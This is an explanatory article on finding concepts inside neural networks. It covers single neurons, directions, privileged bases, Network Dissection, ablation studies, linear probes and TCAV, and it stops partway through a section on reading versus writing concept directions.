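# Finding concepts in neural networks without labels: from single neurons to directions, subspaces and learned dictionaries

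## Neurons, directions and concepts inside a layer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure sets the weights, the millions or billions of multipliers that act on those numbers. Nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers should mean, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. Concept discovery is the part of their research that looks inside the network for properties of the input that a person can name, such as "dog" or "French text".

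*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the search for concepts inside neural networks to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators discussed how several units together can represent one concept, and to Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of the inner states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word. Networks are now far larger, but researchers still have to find the concepts in lists of numbers.

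### What a layer produces

For one input, a layer produces an activation vector, which is a list of d numbers. In a convolutional image network, the layer slides d small filters across the picture and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, so every patch of the picture has its own activation vector. A layer with 512 filters and a 14-by-14 grid of positions produces 196 vectors of 512 numbers per picture.

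Most language models are transformers, where the bookkeeping takes a little longer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The network is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the stream:

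stream after the block = stream before the block + attention output + MLP output

The MLP part multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long. It applies a nonlinear function to each number in that list, then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream. The long list in the middle holds the MLP activations.

A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector. In a transformer, the word usually means a hidden unit of the MLP, though some researchers also use it for the coordinates of any layer's output.

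"Concept" is harder to define. Many researchers write "feature" instead, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them. If a concept is defined as a property of inputs that a person can name, anyone can at least check whether a given photograph or sentence has it. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the concept.

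### Reading a vector along an axis and along a slant

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so each activation vector can be plotted as a point on graph paper. If photograph P gives neuron 1 the value 7 and neuron 2 the value 1, its activation vector is (7, 1).

A direction is a vector of length 1. To read an activation vector along a direction, multiply the matching entries and add up the products; this is the dot product. Along (1, 0), the axis of neuron 1, the reading for P is 1 × 7 + 0 × 1 = 7, which is just the value of neuron 1. A neuron is therefore a direction too, one that happens to lie along an axis. The slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes both neurons, and along it P gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5. Two more photographs fill out the picture:

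| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| R | 7 | 6 | 9 |

If the slanted direction tracks "dog", neither neuron alone is enough to determine how much "dog" is present. P and Q contain the same amount, although their values for neuron 1 are quite different. P and R have the same value for neuron 1, but R contains almost twice as much "dog".

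The projection of P onto the slanted direction is the point (3, 4), five steps from the origin along that direction. (Researchers also use "projection" for the number 5 itself.) Subtracting the projection from P leaves the remainder (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the direction and so has a reading of zero along it. Writing to the direction means adding steps of it to a point. Adding two steps to P gives (8.2, 2.6), which changes the values of both neurons and raises the reading from 5 to 7.

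Some concepts may take more than one number to represent. A subspace is the set of all combinations of several directions, such as a plane inside a layer with three neurons. If P's third neuron has the value 2, P's full vector is (7, 1, 2). P's reading in the plane that combines (0.6, 0.8, 0) with (0, 0, 1) is then the pair (5, 2).

A coordinate, a direction or a subspace could therefore represent a concept. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that these differ in how hard they are to search. A researcher can examine a layer's neurons one by one without any additional method. Groups of neurons are harder to search because n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups, though that number is still finite. There are infinitely many directions that combine several neurons, and finding a good one requires a separate procedure on top of the network.

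Some evidence suggests that concepts combine by addition in a network's activations. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, fed an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The activation vectors of the first two pictures added up to roughly the vector of the third. The same was true of ten further sets of pictures, but not of the raw pixels. If concepts add in this way, subtracting the vector for "ball" from the vector for "pink ball" should leave something close to a direction for "pink". There is no obvious reason for this direction to lie along a neuron's axis.

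### Why some axes are special

Whether a neuron's axis deserves more attention than any slanted direction depends on what the network does with the vector next.

If we turn the graph paper so that its axes run along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the coordinates of photograph P change from (7, 1) to (5, −5). If the next layer computes a weighted sum with weights 1 and 2, the original coordinates give 7 + 2 = 9. In the turned coordinates, the same weights become 2.2 and 0.4, and the sum is still 11 − 2 = 9. As long as the next step only computes weighted sums, we can turn the axes by any angle and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's behavior, so the original axes are one of infinitely many equivalent choices.

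A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately removes this freedom. ReLU, a common example, replaces every negative number with zero, so it changes the vector (4, −3) to (4, 0). In the turned coordinates the same vector is (0, −5), which ReLU changes to (0, 0). The result depends on where the axes lie, so the axes are a real feature of the network's computation. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

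This happens in the middle of an MLP but not in the residual stream, which layers read from and write to through matrices. Layers also rescale the vector before reading it, but that makes almost no difference to the argument. Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have privileged axes, but that its residual stream does not. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate of the stream stands for.

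Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested the mechanism by training small networks to reproduce their own input and changing only the nonlinear function. One version applied the squashing function tanh to each coordinate separately. The other applied tanh to the length of the whole vector and kept its direction, so that no axis was special. The two functions agree for any vector that lies on an axis. Activation vectors tended to gather into discrete clusters arranged around the axes in the first version, but stayed spread out in the second. The networks were deliberately minimal, and the result shows only that the nonlinearity can produce such structure by itself.

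Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they looked for the smallest set of units that would keep the model choosing correctly between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when they fixed all the other units at their average values. The set was about 100 times smaller when they picked from the MLP activations than when they picked from the MLP's output, which is only a linear mixture of those activations. They hypothesize that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

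In large transformers, however, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. This complicates the view that the stream's axes are arbitrary, because large values should then spread over many coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found between 20 and 60 such outlier coordinates, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. They then randomly rotated the stream of a trained model and adjusted every matrix to match, and its performance barely changed. Models they trained with random rotations built in learned just as well, and their residual streams no longer had the outliers.

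So the network can work without those coordinates being special. The three researchers provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so favors the coordinate axes even where the network's computation doesn't depend on them. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) adds support from a different part of the transformer, the attention heads. Singh trained pairs of models that initially computed exactly the same function but differed by a rotation inside those heads. Each pair stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam the relevant weight products differed by 56%. *S2D* (2026), a paper on running networks at low numerical precision, cites further studies in which models trained without Adam developed much milder outliers.

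A coordinate can thus stand out statistically without representing anything a person could name. In MLP layers, a privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

### Three questions about any carrier

A researcher who has found a promising neuron, direction or subspace still has to ask three questions, which often have different answers: can the concept be read from it, does the network use it, and is it one of the network's own units?

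*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely present from information that can be extracted with a single direction, and considers how complex a method would be needed to extract the rest. A concept might hold when exactly one of two neurons is on, so that the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the concept and (0, 0) and (1, 1) lack it. The two neurons together fully determine whether the concept holds, but no single direction with a cutoff value classifies all four cases correctly. Failing to read a concept along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

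To test use, a researcher has to intervene. Mueller and colleagues describe the standard measure, the indirect effect. Choose an output score m, run the network on an input x while the carrier z has its natural value z₁, then run it again with the carrier forced to another value z₂:

indirect effect = m(x, with z = z₁) − m(x, with z forced to z₂)

Suppose the score is how much more strongly the network predicts "are" than "is" after the words "The parents". If the score is 4.0 in the normal run and 0.5 when the researcher replaces the carrier's value with its value from a run on "The parent", the indirect effect is 3.5, and the carrier matters for that choice.

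How easily a concept can be read from a layer's vectors can be a poor guide to whether the network uses it there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions held only faint traces of the total count, but swapping them changed the network's answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to read at those same positions, but swapping the vectors had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. It took a direction that separates true from false statements and broke it into smaller components. Switching off components that also strongly influenced the model's answers flipped up to 27% of its outputs. Switching off an equal number that mattered only for the truth reading flipped 6%, and switching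 off random ones flipped 1%.

The hardest question to settle is whether a carrier is the network's own unit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, speak of carving a network "at its joints". Suppose a network has separate directions for terriers and poodles but none for dogs in general. A researcher could still read "dog" along a blend of the two, and changing that blend would change the output. The blend would pass the tests of reading and use, even though it was the researcher's invention. Sharkey and colleagues add that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the units it is looking for, so there is no agreed test for this question.

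### With labels and without

In supervised discovery, the researcher chooses a concept, collects examples with and without it, labels them, and looks for a neuron, direction or subspace that separates the two groups. In unsupervised discovery, the researcher looks for recurring structure in unlabelled activation vectors and names it afterwards. The distinction applies only to the search for concepts, so searching an image classifier's activations without using labels is unsupervised even if the classifier was trained on labelled photographs.

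A supervised search can show that a concept can be read from a layer's activations, and an intervention can then show that the network uses it, but the researcher has to supply the list of concepts. Unsupervised methods therefore appeal to people who want to find the network's own units. Many of these methods stack n activation vectors as the rows of a matrix A and approximate it as A ≈ ZD. The c rows of D are directions, called the atoms of a dictionary, and each row of Z is a code that gives the amount of each atom needed to rebuild one activation vector.

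Photograph P has the code (7, 1) when the dictionary is the two neuron axes, and (5, −5) when it is the turned axes from before. Both dictionaries rebuild P perfectly, so we can't choose between them by accuracy alone.

Researchers first looked for one neuron per concept. They then found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts, and began to suspect superposition, the storage of more concepts than neurons along overlapping directions. This history raises three questions: why researchers started with single neurons, why they moved on to directions and subspaces, and how they could then find concepts without labels when many different dictionaries fit the same activation vectors.

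## Why concepts were first sought in single neurons

The idea that one neuron might represent one concept came from neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the human brain that fired for particular people. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a university course page, one of these cells fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. Such cells are informally called "grandmother neurons".

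The biological evidence was less clear-cut than the term "grandmother cell" suggests. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out that the grandmother cell began as a joke, and that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Artificial networks gave researchers two further reasons to start with neurons. One was the privileged basis that functions such as ReLU create. The other was that single neurons are easy to study. A researcher can run a large set of images through the network, sort them by one neuron's value and look at the images at the top. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote this procedure as a formula:

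x′ = the image x with the largest value of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩

Here φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x, eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. A layer with 512 neurons gives 512 rankings to look through, and producing them requires no labels.

### Early finds

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) tested whether a network could develop a face detector from unlabelled images alone. They trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They tested each neuron on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces, and tried 20 cutoff values per neuron. The best neuron distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%.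 When the researchers removed images with faces from the training data, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The network was also sensitive to cat faces and human bodies.

In 2014, Bolei Zhou and colleagues found object detectors in a network trained only to classify scenes. One unit responded to table lamps, although the training labels named only the type of place.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a similar unit in a text network. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character of 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they fitted a simple classifier to its activations, they found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A cutoff on this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Holding the unit's value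 at 1 made the network write positive reviews, and holding it at −1 made it write negative ones, although some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported a "Spider-Man" neuron in the final layer of CLIP, a vision system from OpenAI. OpenAI remarked on how closely it resembled the Halle Berry cell from neuroscience, the field where the search for concepts in single neurons began.

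None of these networks was trained with labels for these concepts, but researchers often used labels to find the neurons afterwards. Le and colleagues identified their face neuron with a labelled test set, and Radford and colleagues found their sentiment neuron with a classifier trained on labelled reviews. We also can't infer much about the thousands of other neurons in these networks from a few impressive ones.

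### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored every unit of a convolutional image network against a long list of concepts, rather than picking out examples. A unit here is one filter, with its responses at every position in the image.

The list of concepts came from Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which combines five existing image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, materials, parts, objects and whole scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg can be labeled "cat", "leg" and "black".

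For each unit, the method then works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled image, and fill the gaps by interpolation. Halfway between a position with activation 2 and a neighboring one with activation 6, the enlarged map has the value 4.
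4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
5. Compare the unit's mask with the labelled mask for each concept.

The comparison in the last step uses a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (pixels in both masks, summed over images) / (pixels in at least one mask, summed over images)

Suppose we test whether a unit detects dogs, using two photographs of 100 pixels each. The first shows a dog and the second shows only a sofa.

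| Photograph | Unit's mask | Labelled "dog" | In both | In at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 12 | 30 | 10 | 32 |
| Sofa | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The score is 10/40 = 0.25. Both the 20 dog pixels the unit missed and the 10 pixels it marked where there was no dog lower the score.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If a unit passes this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest score. To rate a layer, they count the concepts that have at least one detector.

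High scores are hard to reach because each unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the total area, so a cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. If a concept fills 5% of the area, a mask that lies entirely inside it still scores only 0.5/5 = 0.10. On the *Network Dissection* project page, most of the units shown for objects such as dogs, trains and airplanes score between about 0.09 and 0.29. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

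Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment in AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognize places. Paid raters looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute this poor result to Broden, which has too few colors and textures to describe what many first-layer units respond to.

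*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, broke the results down by type of concept. Of the units that people could interpret, 2 out of 57 in the first layer were object detectors, compared with 114 out of 194 in the last convolutional layer. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced detectors for many more concepts, although the network's accuracy barely changed. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, produced detectors for few new concepts.

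Network Dissection requires extensive labelling, because it can find a concept only if people have already marked it in a set of images, usually pixel by pixel. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, lists the same limitation. A missing concept can also lead to a misleading label. People described one AlexNet unit as detecting horizontal lines, but the method labelled it "crosswalk". Researchers can therefore use the method only to check for concepts that somebody has already thought of.

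### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues could score any unit, so they could test whether neurons match concepts better than other directions in a layer do. Most directions might match some concept, in which case neurons would be interpretable only because directions in general are. Alternatively, such matches might be rare, and training might align concepts with individual neurons.

Bau et al. (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the original units. They ran Network Dissection on the new coordinates as if they were units, and found detectors for 80% fewer concepts than among the original units. When they rotated the axes gradually, the number of concepts with a detector fell as the rotation grew.

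The rotation didn't remove any information, because adjusting the next layer's weights can undo it. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the top layers from scratch on each version of the activations, the network reached 51.9% accuracy with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on objects, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

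This is good evidence that the axes of these networks are special, and it fits the argument from elementwise nonlinearities. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, seemed to weaken the effect. It left accuracy about the same but made the units much less interpretable. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training.

The experiment compared neurons only with randomly chosen directions, so it did not test whether a direction chosen to fit a concept would do better than the best neuron.

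### Random directions that look meaningful

Four years before Network Dissection, Szegedy and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They replaced the axis eᵢ in their formula with a random direction v and looked at the images with the highest readings. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared features such as a loop at the lower left, as did those for a single unit. They saw the same pattern with photographs in AlexNet. They found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of such units, and concluded that a layer's concepts belong to the space as a whole.

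Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran a more controlled version of the test on a language model. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early transformer, and took the final vector of a marker placed at the start of each sentence. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest on one coordinate of the vector, some contained those that scored highest along a random direction, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single coordinates, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets.

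The patterns also differed between collections. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, each coordinate examined had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

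Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the layout of the vectors. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighborhood and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the neighborhood furthest along a given direction differs from one collection to the next.

They did find some directions with a stable meaning by checking whether a word became steadily more or less common along a coordinate. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the word-coordinate pairs they tested showed such a trend, far more than the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections.

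The coordinates in this study belong to the vector passed between BERT's layers, not to the hidden units of an MLP. There was little reason to expect those axes to be special, so the near tie between coordinates and random directions is weak evidence against MLP neurons. It is much stronger evidence against the method of looking at top examples, because if 82% of random directions pass that test, passing it is very weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept.

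This also helps to reconcile Szegedy and colleagues' findings with the rotation experiment. Looking at top examples shows whether the inputs with the strongest activations have something in common. Network Dissection measures how well a unit's strong activations match a concept across a whole dataset, so it penalizes both false alarms and misses. Suppose the ten photographs that activate a direction most strongly all show dogs, but only 50 of the 1,000 photographs above the threshold do, and the dataset contains 1,000 dog photographs. Judged by its top ten, the direction looks like a perfect dog detector. If we count whole photographs instead of pixels, its IoU is 50/(1,000 + 1,000 − 50), or about 0.026, below the cutoff.

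Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a real case of this in the rotated version of AlexNet, where the best direction for "head" had top images that looked highly consistent but a lower IoU than the best single unit. Random directions can therefore look as meaningful as neurons when judged by their top images, yet match far fewer concepts overall. This comparison depends on Broden's list of concepts, because a random direction that closely tracked an unlisted concept would count as a failure.

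### Do selective neurons matter to the network?

A neuron can match a concept well without having much influence on the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by measuring how strongly each unit favored one class of image:

selectivity = (mean for the favorite class − mean for all other classes) / (sum of the two means)

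A unit with an average activation of 6 for buses and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to buses has a selectivity of 1.

They then set each unit's activation to zero, which is called ablation, and measured how much the network's performance dropped. If selective units mattered most to performance, removing them should have done the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for small color photographs it was −0.428, which means that removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, removing selective units again did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They also noted that they had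 measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for other concepts such as parts or textures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy was the wrong measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a version of AlexNet that recognized 365 types of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

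The bed unit was one of many such units. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the ten most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing ten random units made almost no difference. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most.

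The network will probably get worse at recognizing some of the 365 classes whatever one removes, so these figures need a baseline. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rotated the layer and removed random directions for comparison. Removing real units did damage that was more concentrated in particular classes, which supports the rotation experiment with evidence about what the network uses.

Ablation can also miss important information, because a network may hold several copies of it and removing one then does little harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that reliance on ablation may explain why different studies disagreed. They add that ablating a trained network can't show whether its units needed to become selective in the first place, so they changed the training procedure to raise or lower selectivity directly. *On the special role of class-selective neurons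 in early training* (2023) used similar methods and found that suppressing selectivity early in training impaired learning. Selective units may therefore help a network learn even if the trained network could do without some of them.

### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers turned away from single neurons mainly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known example, a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We can't tell from a high value of this neuron which of the four is present.

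Network Dissection can easily miss this problem because it keeps only the best label for each unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues noticed one unit in Inception v1 that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. One can guess at a visual similarity within each pair, but a single label would be incomplete.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't by itself show that a layer has more concepts than neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular concept directions away from the axes is enough to produce one. If a layer with two neurons represents only two concepts, "dog" along (0.6, 0.8) and "outdoors" along (−0.8, 0.6), both raise the value of neuron 2. Bricken and colleagues suspected superposition, which would force concepts to share neurons.

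Two studies from 2023 suggested that most neurons in language models are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer transformer were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it responded to. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to write and score explanations of neurons. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

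Both figures reflect the models and tools of the time. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, puts them side by side in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now argues that researchers misread the best-known polysemantic neurons and that most neurons in current models can be understood. In 2023, however, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and they looked for concepts in directions that combine many neurons.

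## Concepts as directions found with labelled examples

The rotation experiment left open whether a direction chosen to fit a concept would do better than the best neuron. Researchers find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a named concept from activation vectors. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the neurons' values with a cutoff. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are a direction in activation space.

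### Combining filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of filters performs than the best single filter. They mainly studied a version of AlexNet trained to recognize objects, and took their concepts from Broden, the set of labelled images used in Network Dissection.

They fitted weights for two tasks. The first was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that show a concept. They set each filter's response at each position to 1 if it passed the threshold from Network Dissection and to 0 otherwise, then learned one weight per filter. If the concept is "dog", a position is marked as "dog" when the weighted sum is above zero. For example, if three filters have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5, a position where the first and third are on gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and is marked, while a position where the second and third are on gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and isn't.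 The second task was classification, which means deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. For this, they averaged each filter's responses over all positions before weighting them.

A single filter is a combination with all the weight on one filter, so the best combination can't do worse than the best filter on the images used for fitting. Fong and Vedaldi therefore compared the two on held-out images. In segmentation, combinations did at least as well as the best filter for 76% to 92% of concepts, depending on the layer. In classification, the range was 85% to 90%. For some colors, combinations scored up to four times as high as the best filter.

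The segmentation test somewhat favors combinations, because a single filter's small mask limits its score, while a combination can mark more of the image. The classification test does not have this limit, so its results are better evidence. When combinations did worse than single filters on that test, the usual reason was a shortage of examples. In the last convolutional layer, combinations did worse on 133 concepts, 103 of which had at most 20 positive training images.

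Most concepts needed several filters, but far fewer than the whole layer. Segmentation scores in the last convolutional layer peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colors.

Since each concept now had its own list of weights, Fong and Vedaldi could also compare concepts. They used cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the segmentation weights, the closest concept to "dog" was "cat", with a similarity of 0.81. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gave a vector whose nearest concept was "sky", although the similarity was only 0.17.

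### Testing whether a class depends on a concept

A probe can find a direction that the network ignores. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, combined a probe with a test of its effect on the output. They called the probe's direction a concept activation vector (CAV) and the test TCAV, for "testing with CAVs". To test whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, the method works as follows:

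1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer. In a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues joined the activation vectors of all positions into one long vector.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV, v.
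5. For each zebra photograph x, with activation vector a, calculate how fast the zebra score h rises as a moves along v: S(x) = ∇h(a) · v. The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each neuron's value.
6. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

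Suppose the layer has two neurons, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 |
| 5 | (3, −1) | 1.0 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the values, so photographs 1 and 2 contribute equally, although the network's output is ten times as sensitive to stripes for the first.

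The repeated runs matter because any set of images produces a CAV, even a random set. In the layer just before the output, the class score is a weighted sum, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. A single run there gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, even if the direction is meaningless. Over many runs, meaningless directions should point either way about equally often, so their scores should average about 0.5. In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test eliminated it.

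Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered when networks classified images as fire engines, and "female" when they classified images as aprons, although the networks' own labels included neither concept. For one class, 30 images per concept from a search engine were enough to test whether a concept mattered.

They also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. The TCAV scores closely tracked whether each network relied on the caption or the image. Fifty people judged the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and were right 52% of the time, about as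 often as by guessing.

Passing the significance test doesn't show that a CAV represents the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, the top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. A property that often appears in the positive examples can become part of the direction even if it isn't part of the concept.

### Reading a concept and writing it

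The direction that best detects a concept in a network's activations can differ from the direction in which the concept changes those activations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied the explanation to artificial networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks*.

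Suppose a layer with two neurons writes "beard" by adding (1, 0) and "necktie" by adding (1, 1). We can leave the lengths as they are to keep the numbers simple. There are then four kinds of photograph:

| Photograph | Activation vector | Reading with (1, −1) | Reading with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beard and necktie | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Beard only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Necktie only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
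| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The best linear classifier for "beard" has weights proportional to (1, −1), which separate the photographs perfectly. The writing direction (1, 0) classifies beards less well because it gives the same value for a beard alone and a necktie alone. Neuron 2 holds no information about beards, but the classifier needs it to subtract the necktie's contribution to neuron 1.

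The classifier's weights, (1, −1), are a poor choice for writing a concept into the activations. This vector equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to an activation vector adds two units of "beard" and removes one unit of "necktie".

A common alternative is the difference of means, which is the average activation vector of the photographs with beards minus the average of those without. If half the photographs in each group show neckties, the averages are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Their difference is (1, 0), which is the writing direction.

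In real photographs, however, beards and neckties tend to occur together. If four in five bearded people wear neckties and only one in five of the others does, the averages become (1.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2). The difference of means is now (1.6, 0.6), or one unit of "beard" plus 0.6 units of "necktie", so it has tilted toward the necktie direction. The classifier's weights are still (1, −1), tilted away from the necktie direction, because they separate the photographs perfectly whatever the proportions.

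For one standard classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, a formula connects the two:

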